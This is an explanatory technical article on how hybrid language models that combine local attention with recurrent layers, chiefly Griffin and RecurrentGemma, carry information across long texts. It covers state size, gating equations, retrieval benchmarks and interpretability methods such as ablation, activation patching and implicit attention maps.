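# How distant information travels in language models that combine local attention with recurrent layers

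## Attention, recurrence and the tracing of information

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A good prediction often depends on something far back, such as a name from ten pages earlier, and the model's architecture determines how that information can reach the point of prediction. Transformers, the dominant architecture since 2017, use attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. Recurrent networks, an older design, process the text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Hybrid models contain both attention layers and recurrent layers. In some hybrids, attention covers only a recent stretch of text, so older information has to travel mainly in the summary. The best-known examples are Griffin and RecurrentGemma, both from Google DeepMind. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, is often grouped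 with them, but some of its attention layers cover the whole text.

Researchers usually trace how a model arrives at its output by following attention from one token to another. This method was developed on transformers, and it is hard to apply to the summary a recurrent layer keeps, because that summary mixes many tokens together.

### The residual stream and the attention head

At each token's position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a learned code for the token. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. An early layer can pass information to a much later one by adding a vector in a direction that the later layer's weights are sensitive to. What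 a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream.

A head makes two separate decisions: where to look and what to copy. For the first, it computes a query from the residual stream at the current position $i$ and a key from the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. For the second, the head computes a value from the stream $x_j$ at each of those positions. Its output is the weighted mix of these values, multiplied by one more matrix.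 Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the query and key but not on $W_V$ or $W_O$. Once the weights are fixed, the query and key have no further effect on what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model that has only attention layers, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the final scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so they can be split exactly into a contribution from each token.

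The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, a table with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. In a transformer, only attention carries information between positions, so the patterns of all the heads list every direct transfer that could have happened, with its weight. This is why people draw them as arrows between words. But a large weight doesn't show what the head copied, and by the middle layers the vector at position $j$ holds a good deal besides token $j$, because earlier heads have copied other information into it.

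Following a fact through the model therefore requires tracing it through several components. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta" again, and treat each name as one token. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Kowalski" also holds the information that "Marta" came before it. In the second layer, a head's query at the later "Marta" matches that information, so the head attends to "Kowalski" and copies it forward as the prediction. Each step appears as one arrow in the attention patterns.

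### Windows and running summaries

Attention over a whole text takes a lot of memory. A model that generates text token by token stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store, called the attention cache or KV cache, grows with every token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 that uses ordinary attention in all 52 layers and needs 208 KiB of cache per token. At the model's full context of 524,288 tokens, the cache for a single text takes up 104 GiB.

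Local attention limits computation and memory use because each position attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, the window, and the model can discard older keys and values. Information can still travel further than one window by passing through several layers. With a window of four tokens, position 10 can draw on position 7, which in the layer below could draw on position 4. The nominal reach is roughly the number of local attention layers times the window. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) calculate a reach of 3,072 tokens for a model with 24 such layers and a window of 128, but they think models are unlikely to use all of it in practice.

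A recurrent layer keeps a set of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of attending to a window of earlier tokens. At each token, it computes a new state from the old state and the current residual stream, then adds an output based on the new state to the stream. The state stays the same size regardless of the number of tokens, and it is the layer's only record of what came before, so it serves as a running summary. Recurrent layers include state-space layers such as Mamba and the various kinds of linear attention. For tracing information, they differ mainly in the shape of the state.

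The simpler shape is a vector state, with one number per channel and a separate update for each. Take two channels. At every token the first keeps 0.9 of its old content and the second keeps 0.5, and then each adds whatever the token contributes. Let the first token contribute (1, 1), the second nothing, and the third (0, 2):

$$(1,\,1) \;\to\; (0.9,\,0.5) \;\to\; (0.81,\,2.25).$$

The first channel still holds most of the first token's contribution. In the second channel, 0.25 comes from the first token and 2 from the third, but the state contains only the total, and no later operation can recover the two contributions from that number alone. Griffin's recurrent layers work this way, except that they compute a new fraction to keep at each token.

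A matrix state stores values under keys. Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM, three widely used recurrent designs, all have one. In the plainest version, which Cabannes and colleagues take as their starting point, each token adds the product of a key and a value, $H_t = H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, and a query reads the state out as $q^\top H$. Store the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1):

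$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\2 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1) and the query (0, 1) returns (2, 5), both exact. Now add a third pair, the value (10, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The state becomes

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}9 & 1\\10 & 5\end{pmatrix},$$

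and the query (1, 0) returns (9, 1) where it used to return (3, 1). Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular keys, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Real layers have many more dimensions, and most add gates that fade out old content, but the limit is of the same kind. Softmax attention suffers much less from this interference, and the price is that it has to keep every key and value.

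Whether its state is a vector or a matrix, a recurrent layer never computes a row of weights over earlier tokens. An investigator can record the state before and after each token and still not know which earlier token a piece of information came from. With a matrix state, the investigator can at least examine the query used to read it, which a vector state doesn't have.

### Ablation, transplants and the needle test

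When there is no attention map to inspect, researchers can trace information by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they switch a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and see which abilities the model loses. In a transplant, also called activation patching, they copy an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

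Ablation and transplanting can give different results for the same component, as Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, which studied Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model from Alibaba. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about the value of one key. When they zeroed the output of recurrent layers 16 to 18, the model still answered every question correctly, though its margin in favour of the right answer fell by half. For the transplant, they used two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, and copied the output of those three layers at the final position from one run to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the other prompt's question. These layers therefore determine which answer the model gives, but ablating them had little effect on its answers because later attention layers compensated for the loss.

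The first three recurrent layers gave the opposite result. Zeroing them eliminated retrieval, while transplanting their output at the final position changed nothing. Zeng and colleagues found that zeroing these layers also raised perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, from 10.6 to 1,059. The model had more or less stopped working as a language model, so the ablation is not good evidence that these layers have a special role in retrieval.

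Both methods need a task in which the relevant information has a known place in the prompt. The usual choice for long texts is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one fact, such as a code number assigned to a city, in a long stretch of irrelevant filler and asks for it at the end. Varying the length of the filler and the position of the fact shows how far the model can carry it. The test counts only the exact item, so a model that fails may still have kept the topic or language of a distant passage.

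Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with no recurrent layers, after restricting its attention to 256 tokens (the first four tokens of the text and the most recent 252). In one version of the test, the model found the needle 91.8% of the time in prompts of about 500 tokens, 34.8% at 1,000 and 14.6% at 4,000. In some of the successes at 4,000 tokens, the needle was probably inside the window. The model has 32 layers, so the stacked-window path nominally reaches about 8,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest prompts. Llama's original training used no windows and so did not require it to relay facts in this way. A model trained with local attention from the start might do better. Even so, nominal reach is clearly a poor guide to how far information actually travels.

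### Local and global hybrids

The most important fact about a hybrid, for tracing distant information, is whether any of its attention layers can reach the whole context. Local hybrids, in which none can, include Griffin, RecurrentGemma, and two research models, Samba and SWAX, that combine recurrent layers with sliding windows. Once a fact has dropped out of the window, it can influence the output only through a recurrent state, the stacked-window path, or both. In *Griffin*, De, Smith and colleagues (2024) intended local attention to model the recent past accurately and the recurrent layers to transmit information over long distances.

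A global hybrid keeps at least some attention layers without a window. Jamba, for example, has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Distant context need not pass through Jamba's recurrent layers, because a full-attention layer can read it directly from the cache at any distance. The recurrent layers may well help, for instance by shaping the query or changing what is stored at the distant position. But if Jamba retrieves a needle from 50,000 tokens back, that is not evidence that a recurrent state carried it.

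Nearly all the open hybrids of 2026 have attention layers that can draw on the whole context. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) selectively lists 59 model releases up to 22 September 2026. Of the 27 from 2026, nine have recurrent layers, among them Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. All nine combine these with full attention or with sparse attention, which selects a limited number of tokens from anywhere in the context. The recurrent hybrids that Raschka lists for October and November follow the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 sparse-attention layers.

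One reason is probably that a few global layers add fairly little to the cache. An NVIDIA model from October 2026 with eight full-attention layers and 40 Mamba-2 layers needs 8 KiB of cache per token, about a twenty-sixth of what the 33-billion-parameter coding model needs. The other reason is retrieval. The Japanese company Preferred Networks started its PLaMo 2 models as local hybrids on the Samba pattern. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), it switched them to full attention partway through training to overcome their limits in long-context retrieval.

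Local hybrids have not quite disappeared. In October 2026, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026, *Learning to Learn a Language*) released one with public weights and three linear-attention layers for each local attention layer. It is a small research model with 300 million parameters, trained on artificial sequences rather than human language. It processes text byte by byte, and its attention window is 262,144 bytes, a quarter of the length of its longest training sequences. Most documents would fit entirely inside that window, so the local layers would act as full attention on them.

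## Griffin and RecurrentGemma: a small state behind a 2,000-token window

De and colleagues introduced Griffin in February 2024 along with Hawk, a model with the same kind of recurrent layer but no attention. Hawk is a useful control because anything it retains from far back in a text has to be in its recurrent state.

Hawk and Griffin are both stacks of blocks, each with a recurrent or attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Every block in Hawk is recurrent. Griffin repeats a pattern of two recurrent blocks followed by one local-attention block, whose window is normally 1,024 tokens. The heads of an attention layer have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which keeps the attention cache small.

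De and colleagues trained Griffin and a transformer with global attention on the same data, and Griffin predicted text slightly better at every size they compared. The 7-billion-parameter Griffin averaged 65.8% on six standard benchmarks. Meta's Llama-2 of the same size averaged 65.3% after training on nearly seven times as much text, though the training sets differed.

Google DeepMind then built RecurrentGemma, a family of models with public weights, on the same design. According to *RecurrentGemma* (2024), the only change to the architecture is a constant that scales up the token vectors at the input. The models have about 2 and 9 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. Google DeepMind trained them on 2 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192. By the end of such a sequence, three quarters of the text lies outside the window, so carrying information from that text forward could improve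 a model's predictions. On ordinary benchmarks, the models score close to Gemma, Google's transformers of similar size, averaging 44.6 against 45.0 for the smaller model and 56.1 against 56.9 for the larger. Most of these benchmarks use short prompts, though, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models use distant context.

### Inside the recurrent block

A recurrent block sends the current vector from the residual stream through two separate linear maps, creating two branches. One updates the state, and the other controls how much of the state reaches the output.

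On the state branch, the vector first goes through a short convolution. Each channel's new value is a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three tokens before it, with four learned weights per channel. The state's input at "Kowalski" can therefore already contain information about "Marta". Because the convolution moves information between nearby tokens, the attention patterns don't show every transfer, even at close range.

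Next comes the recurrent layer itself, which De and colleagues call the real-gated linear recurrent unit, or RG-LRU. Write $x_t$ for the output of the convolution at token $t$ and $h_t$ for the state. The layer computes

$$r_t = \sigma(W_a x_t + b_a), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + b_x), \qquad a_t = a^{c\,r_t},$$

and then updates each channel of the state separately:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + i_t\,\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;x_t .$$

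Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each channel has its own $a$, a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns in training and keeps fixed afterwards. The constant $c$ is 8.

The recurrence gate $r_t$ controls how fast a channel's old content fades. At $r_t = 0$ the fraction $a_t$ is 1, so the channel keeps all its old content. The square root is then 0, so the channel takes in nothing from the current token. At $r_t = 1$ the old content fades fastest, and the channel keeps the fraction $a^c$ of it. The input gate $i_t$ scales the new content separately, so a channel can fade without taking in much of the current token.

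The recurrence gate can skip a token completely, but it can't erase a channel, which keeps at least a fraction $a^c$ of its content at each token. In Mamba and some older recurrent networks, the corresponding gate can fully replace old content with new. De and colleagues chose a gate biased towards keeping information, and they believe its main use is to reduce the influence of uninformative tokens. This bias makes stale content harder to remove. A channel with $a^c = 0.999$ needs about 690 tokens to lose half of its content, even with the gate fully open.

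Both gates depend only on $x_t$, not on the state, which speeds up training. In the LSTM, a classical recurrent network, the gates depend on the previous state, so each token needs a matrix multiplication that can't start until the previous token is finished. In Griffin, the hardware can compute a layer's gates for all tokens in a few large multiplications, because the whole text is available during training. Only the channel-by-channel update, which takes little compute, has to run in order.

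A recurrent layer can't adjust its gates to what it has already stored. It can't, for example, respond to a phone number stored in a channel by keeping that channel closed to new input. It also can't look up an old value and subtract it, as DeltaNet's update rule does with a matrix state. Higher layers can partly make up for this because their input includes the output of lower recurrent layers, which depends on those layers' states. The restriction also makes analysis easier. Once the gates are known, the state is a linear function of the layer's inputs, so an investigator can rewrite the recurrence as a map between tokens.

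The other branch acts as an output gate. It applies GeLU, which returns nearly zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The block multiplies the result by the state, channel by channel, and a final linear map returns the product to the residual stream. A value can therefore stay in the state for hundreds of tokens with almost no effect on the output, until a later token opens the gate for its channel.

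The output gate is the closest thing Griffin's recurrent layers have to a query, but it selects channels. It can't retrieve a value by its key, as a query to a matrix state does. If ten phone numbers are spread over the same channels, opening the gate on those channels outputs a mixture of all ten.

### How long a stored value lasts

At each token a channel keeps the fraction $a_t$, and over many tokens the fractions multiply. After $n$ tokens, the share of a stored value that remains is

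$$a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n = (a^c)^{\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}.$$

How much old content shrinks depends only on the sum of the gate values, so one token with the gate fully open shrinks it as much as ten tokens with the gate at 0.1. De and colleagues started training with $a^c$ spread evenly between 0.9 and 0.999. For three channels in that range, the table gives the share of old content left after 2,048 tokens, one full RecurrentGemma window. The last column gives each channel's largest possible value of $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$, the factor that multiplies new content.

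| $a^c$ | Left if $r = 1$ | Left if $r = 0.1$ | Left if $r = 0.01$ | Largest factor on new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 13% | 81% | 98% | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 13% | 81% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 | 12% | 0.44 |

Nine out of ten channels start training with $a^c$ below roughly 0.99. Training can change these values, but unless it pushes many of them close to 1, stored information lasts beyond the window only if the recurrence gate stays near 0 for thousands of tokens.

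The square root keeps the state from growing too large. Suppose that $a_t$ is constant and that the inputs are independent, with variance 1. Without the factor, the state would be $x_t + a_t x_{t-1} + a_t^2 x_{t-2} + \cdots$, and its variance would settle at

$$1 + a_t^2 + a_t^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-a_t^2}.$$

The state's variance is about 5 for $a_t = 0.9$ and about 500 for $a_t = 0.999$. Multiplying each input by $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$ brings it back to 1. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) derived this correction and introduced the layer that Griffin adapts. In that work, the initial training loss blew up as the fractions moved towards 1, and the correction helped the model learn from sequences of 16,000 tokens. The earlier layer learns a correction for each channel, while Griffin recomputes the correction at every token, so it changes with the gate.

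The channels that retain information longest therefore add new input most weakly. A token can enter a channel with $a^c = 0.999$ at no more than 4.5% of its strength, about a tenth of what the 0.9 channel allows. A value of 1 that enters the 0.999 channel with both gates fully open arrives as 0.045, and about 0.036 is left after 2,048 further tokens with $r = 0.1$. If those later tokens carry independent values of typical size 1 and the input gate admits them fully, they add up to noise of about 0.58, sixteen times what is left of the stored value.

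With the input gate at 0.01 for the later tokens, the noise drops to about 0.006 and the value stands out again. Both gates are therefore needed, the recurrence gate to slow the fading and the input gate to keep filler out. A model can reduce the effect of the weak write by learning to produce a larger $x_t$ for important tokens, or by spreading one fact over many channels and layers. Still, because the write is weak, a slow channel is much better at keeping one thing among tokens the model can ignore than at keeping everything in a dense list.

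The square root can also make training unstable, because its slope grows without bound as $a_t$ approaches 1. RecurrentGemma's developers capped that slope at 1,000 during training.

### Counting the state against the cache

RecurrentGemma-2B has 26 blocks. Eight full rounds of the pattern take up 24 of them, and two more recurrent blocks follow, which makes 18 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Each recurrent layer keeps 2,560 numbers, so the recurrent state of the whole model is

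$$18 \times 2{,}560 = 46{,}080 \text{ numbers.}$$

For the attention cache, one needs the size of the keys and values. Ji (2024), in *Gemma explained*, a series on Google's developer blog, printed out the model's layers. All ten query heads in an attention layer share a single key and a single value of 256 numbers each. With a full window, the cache comes to

$$8 \text{ layers} \times 2{,}048 \text{ tokens} \times 2 \times 256 = 8{,}388{,}608 \text{ numbers,}$$

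about 182 times the recurrent state. The cache spends 4,096 numbers on each token, so the entire recurrent state takes up as much room as the cache for eleven tokens. The convolutions keep another 138,240 numbers, but these cover only the last three tokens. The 9B model is 38 blocks deep and 4,096 channels wide, and by the same pattern its recurrent state has 106,496 numbers.

These states are small even among recurrent models. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares recurrent layers for hybrids and treats its one vector-state design as the low-capacity baseline. The two pretrained Mamba models in *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) keep 1,048,576 numbers in each layer's state, nearly 23 times as many as all the recurrent layers of RecurrentGemma-2B combined.

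At 16 bits each, however, the state's 46,080 numbers hold about 737,000 bits. A full training sequence of 8,192 tokens would fit in about 147,000, since identifying a token from RecurrentGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 takes at most 18 bits. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model with a fixed-size state must fail more than half the time at copying random strings once the strings contain more bits than the state can hold. RecurrentGemma's training sequences are well within that bound. But the proof allows any way of packing information into the state, while Griffin's layers can only fade a channel and add to it. Jelassi and colleagues also pointed out that a model with enough room may not learn to use it.

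### Copying and induction in small trained models

Jelassi and colleagues challenged recurrent models in general in a paper published the same month as Griffin. They found, for example, that a 410-million-parameter transformer looked up phone numbers better than a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model once the phonebook in the prompt had 70 or more entries. De and colleagues responded by testing Hawk and Griffin on copying and retrieval, using small models trained for those tasks and large pretrained ones.

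The small models had five blocks and about 250,000 parameters. Griffin's version had local attention only in the middle block, so information could not travel through a stack of attention windows. Anything from beyond the window had to travel at least part of the way through a recurrent layer.

In one task, selective copying, the model read 1,024 tokens and had to reproduce the 16 data tokens placed at random among copies of a noise token. Hawk, Griffin with a 512-token window, and a transformer of the same size all learned to do this perfectly. Hawk took much longer to learn than the transformer, but adding a single layer of local attention, as in Griffin, made learning about as fast as the transformer's.

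In the induction task, the model had to recall the token that came right after a special marker in a sequence of random tokens. The training sequences had 256 tokens, and Griffin's window covered 128. Hawk, Griffin and the transformer all solved the task at that length, but the transformer failed on longer sequences. Hawk remained perfect on sequences several orders of magnitude longer than the training sequences, and Griffin also extrapolated very well.

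So the layer can carry an exact token over a great distance, but these tasks require very little storage. With a vocabulary of 16, a token contains at most 4 bits, so induction takes at most 4 bits of memory and selective copying at most 64. The model can also identify the relevant tokens as soon as they appear. The induction task suits a slow channel best because the gates can stay shut until the marker appears, open for one token, and shut again.

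### Loss on long books

De and colleagues tested how well models with about 1 billion parameters and ordinary training predicted text from books they had not trained on, at increasing lengths. The models with recurrent layers had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their predictions kept improving as the text grew to at least four times that length. The transformers did not extrapolate nearly as far. Tests on scientific articles, at lengths of up to 32,768 tokens, gave similar results.

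A loss averaged over a whole text tends to fall with length anyway, because a smaller share of the tokens is near the beginning, where there is little context. Comparing different models at the same length avoids this problem. De and colleagues also trained Hawk and Griffin on sequences of 8,192 tokens, using the same total amount of text. These versions predicted better at 8,192 tokens and beyond than those trained on 2,048-token sequences, but slightly worse on short texts. Hawk has no attention, so its gain must come from better use of the recurrent state. Griffin's gain could in principle also come from the stacked-window path.

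In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, Griffin with a 1,024-token window outperformed a transformer with global attention, though its lead shrank as the sequences grew. Transformers with only local attention did much worse than both. Griffin's recurrent layers evidently contribute something that stacked local attention layers don't. That contribution may not consist entirely of distant information, since recurrent layers may also help with nearby text.

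### The phonebook

De and colleagues tested exact retrieval in pretrained models with the phonebook task from Jelassi and colleagues. The prompt is a list of random names, each with a ten-digit number, followed by two worked examples and a name from the list. The model has to give that person's number. They compared 7-billion-parameter versions of Hawk and Griffin with a 6-billion-parameter transformer. All three had been pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, with no special training for the task.

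Hawk did reasonably well on very short phonebooks and failed as they grew. The transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 2,048 tokens and failed beyond it. Griffin answered perfectly until the prompt reached 1,024 tokens, the length of its attention window. Its accuracy then started to fall, but it still did better than the transformer beyond the training length.

Griffin's accuracy begins to fall at a prompt length that matches its window, which suggests that local attention was doing the exact retrieval. The gradual decline afterwards is not good evidence that the recurrent state was retrieving the more distant entries, because in a prompt of 2,048 tokens roughly half of the list is still inside the window, and a model that could look up only those entries would be right about half the time. Measuring what the state adds would require scoring the entries by their distance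 from the question.

Griffin's accuracy also fell when names and numbers were a little way outside one attention window, even though they were well within the nominal reach of its stacked windows. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks in the usual pattern, which gives it ten local attention layers and a nominal reach of 10,240 tokens. De and colleagues describe the pretrained model as having a single local attention layer, but that description fits their small test network.

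RecurrentGemma has the same weakness. Ji acknowledges that it does worse on needle-in-a-haystack tests and attributes this to the fixed size of its state.

### Why a model can pass the small tests and fail the phonebook

State size is only part of the explanation. A hundred ten-digit numbers contain about 3,300 bits, plus the names. The state of the 7-billion-parameter Hawk has 180,224 values, so it could hold the list many times over if the model encoded it efficiently.

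A more important difference is when the model learns what to look for. In the phonebook task, the name comes after the list, so the model has to store every entry and keep them all distinct. To test this difference directly, Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short key in a string of up to 30 tokens and report what followed it, then tried longer strings. When the key came after the string, the recurrent models did badly on the longer strings. When the key came first, they generalised perfectly, because they only had to store what followed the key. Griffin's induction task is like this easier version, since the marker is always the same and the model has learned it during training. If the phonebook prompt gave the name first, Griffin might do much better.

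Training also matters. Every example in the small tests rewards copying or retrieval, but ordinary text does so only occasionally. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair that has already occurred in the same text, where a model could predict the token by looking back.

They then compared a pretrained transformer with a pretrained DeltaNet, both with about 340 million parameters. Each model read a passage and then predicted the same passage again token by token, with the correct preceding tokens supplied at every step. With a 2,048-token passage, the transformer correctly predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, roughly the same as when the passage had not appeared earlier. After further training on copying alone, it reached 99.8% at that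 length. Its architecture and state size had not changed, so the earlier failure was not caused by too small a state.

The same treatment lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on passages with no earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto got better overall results with a milder treatment. During the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Averaged over four recurrent designs, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, and perplexity rose by 2.0. Ordinary training therefore leaves a good deal of recall ability unused, at least in these models.

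It is uncertain how much of this carries over to Griffin. DeltaNet has a matrix state, and one of its layers in these experiments holds about 130,000 numbers, nearly three times the entire recurrent state of RecurrentGemma-2B. In the matrix-state layers that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested, recall grew roughly in proportion to state size, at about one item for every 32 numbers. That rate can't be assumed to hold for a vector state like Griffin's, which has no keys. Even for matrix states, such laws come from artificial tasks. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives one from a model's dimensions but leaves open whether it holds for language modelling.

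One result from Lindqvist and Orvieto does suggest a difficulty for Griffin. They trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention, which never fades its state, got 91% right, while two designs with a separate fading rate for each channel got 67% and 49%. In many channels, these two designs had not learned to retain nearly all of their state from one token to the next, so they repeatedly erased what they had stored. Griffin also fades each channel separately. Its high minimum retention gives some protection, but to hold a whole phonebook it would still have to learn gates that stay almost shut over long stretches but open for every entry.

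Their measurements also help to explain how longer context can improve predictions on books when exact lookup fails. They compared transformers and recurrent models on rare words that appeared a second time, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the preceding word was different the second time, the recurrent models' loss was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher than the transformer's. (A difference of 0.7 nats means giving the right word about half as much probability.) When the preceding word was the same both times, so that an exact lookup would have found the answer, the gap was 0.52 to 0.85 nats. Recurrent models seem able to use the fact that a word appeared earlier almost as well as a transformer can, but they are much worse at recovering which word followed a particular cue. Knowing which names and topics have come up often helps to predict the text of a novel, but it is useless in a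 phonebook without the link between one name and one number.

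## Rewriting Griffin's recurrence as a map between tokens

Once Griffin has processed a prompt, an investigator can use its gate values to write each recurrent state as a weighted sum of the layer's past inputs. The weights form a table like an attention pattern. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) derives such tables for Griffin, Mamba, RWKV and other recurrent designs.

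### The weight of a source token

At each token, a channel multiplies its old state by $a_t$ and adds $i_t\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\,x_t$, where $x_t$ is the output of the convolution. Expanding the old state in the same way, back to the first token, gives

$$h_t = \sum_{j\le t}\tilde\alpha_{tj}\,x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{tj} = i_j\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\,\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k .$$

The gates at the source token $j$ determine how strongly it enters the state. Each later token, up to and including the destination $t$, then shrinks that contribution by its own factor.

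The convolution comes before this step and the output gate after it. Write $u$ for the channel's values before the convolution. The convolution multiplies them by a matrix $M$, whose rows contain the same four learned weights, shifted by one place from row to row. The output gate multiplies the state at token $t$ by a number $g_t$. For one channel, the whole block is

$$y = \mathrm{diag}(g)\;\tilde\alpha\;M\,u .$$

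Wolf and colleagues leave out the linear maps at either end of the block, because these process each position separately, and they ignore biases.

Take three tokens with $a = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0.6)$ and input gates $(1,\,0.5,\,1)$. These fractions are lower than Griffin's usual ones, but they make the square roots simple: 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The recurrence alone gives

$$\tilde\alpha = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0.64 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0.384 & 0.18 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

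The first token enters at 0.8. By the third token its weight is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.384$. Now let the convolution add half of the previous token's value to each token, and let the output gate be $(1,\,0,\,2)$:

$$\tilde\alpha M = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0.79 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0.474 & 0.58 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{diag}(g)\,\tilde\alpha M = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.948 & 1.16 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

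The convolution raises the first token's weight at the third token from 0.384 to 0.474, because part of the first token now also enters the state with the second. The middle row of the final matrix is zero because the output gate is closed there, although the state contains both of the first two tokens. The last row sums to about 3.7. Unlike softmax weights, the entries of this matrix can have any size, and a negative convolution weight can make them negative.

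### How well the maps explain behaviour

Wolf and colleagues tested the maps by using them to score how relevant each part of an input was to a model's decision. Their main baseline was their own earlier map for Mamba, which covered only the core recurrence, not the convolution or the output gate. In one test, they masked the pixels of an image in order of relevance and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are. In another test, they checked how well the relevant pixels overlapped with the object in the picture. The transformer column shows results for a vision transformer with an established attribution method.

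| Test on images | Core recurrence only | Full map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant pixels masked first (higher is better) | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

They also tested Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on school science questions. When they added words in order of relevance, the full map scored 0.934 and 0.939, against 0.915 and 0.918 for the earlier one. When they removed the least relevant words first, the full map lowered the error from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082.

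The comparison between the two Mamba maps is more informative because both explain the same model, whereas the vision transformer is a different model whose own sensitivity to masking affects its scores. None of the numerical tests used Griffin, which appears only in a figure showing RecurrentGemma-2B's maps at three depths. In that figure, links between distant tokens become more visible in the deeper layers, but the prompt has only 32 tokens, so the links span at most 31 tokens and the whole prompt fits easily inside the attention window.

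Wolf and colleagues also left parts out of the vision map while keeping the model unchanged. Without the output gate, the overlap score fell from 62.5 to 55.8. Leaving out the convolution lowered the score more, even though it spans only a few tokens. The score fell to 50.6, below the 53.2 they got from the core recurrence alone.

### What the short convolution contributes

This may be because the convolution can link neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small models trained on associative recall. The model reads key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a key, such as "C", and has to give the matching value, 3. Each text had 32 pairs.

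They first corrupted the key inside its pair. In the largest Mamba model, this lowered the probability of the right answer from 90% to 5%. Then they transplanted the original activations at one position, just before the second layer. In the transformer, a transplant at the value's position completely restored the answer, because the first layer had already copied the key onto the value, as in the induction circuit. In Mamba, the same transplant had almost no effect. A transplant at the position of the final question, however, restored the probability to 90%, so Mamba's first layer had completed the lookup by itself.

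Inside that layer, the convolution associated keys with values, and the recurrence only handled retrieval. Oddly, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had at least partly learned the task, the convolution moved the key's information past the value to the next key. When Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution to a single token or removed it, Mamba failed to learn the task.

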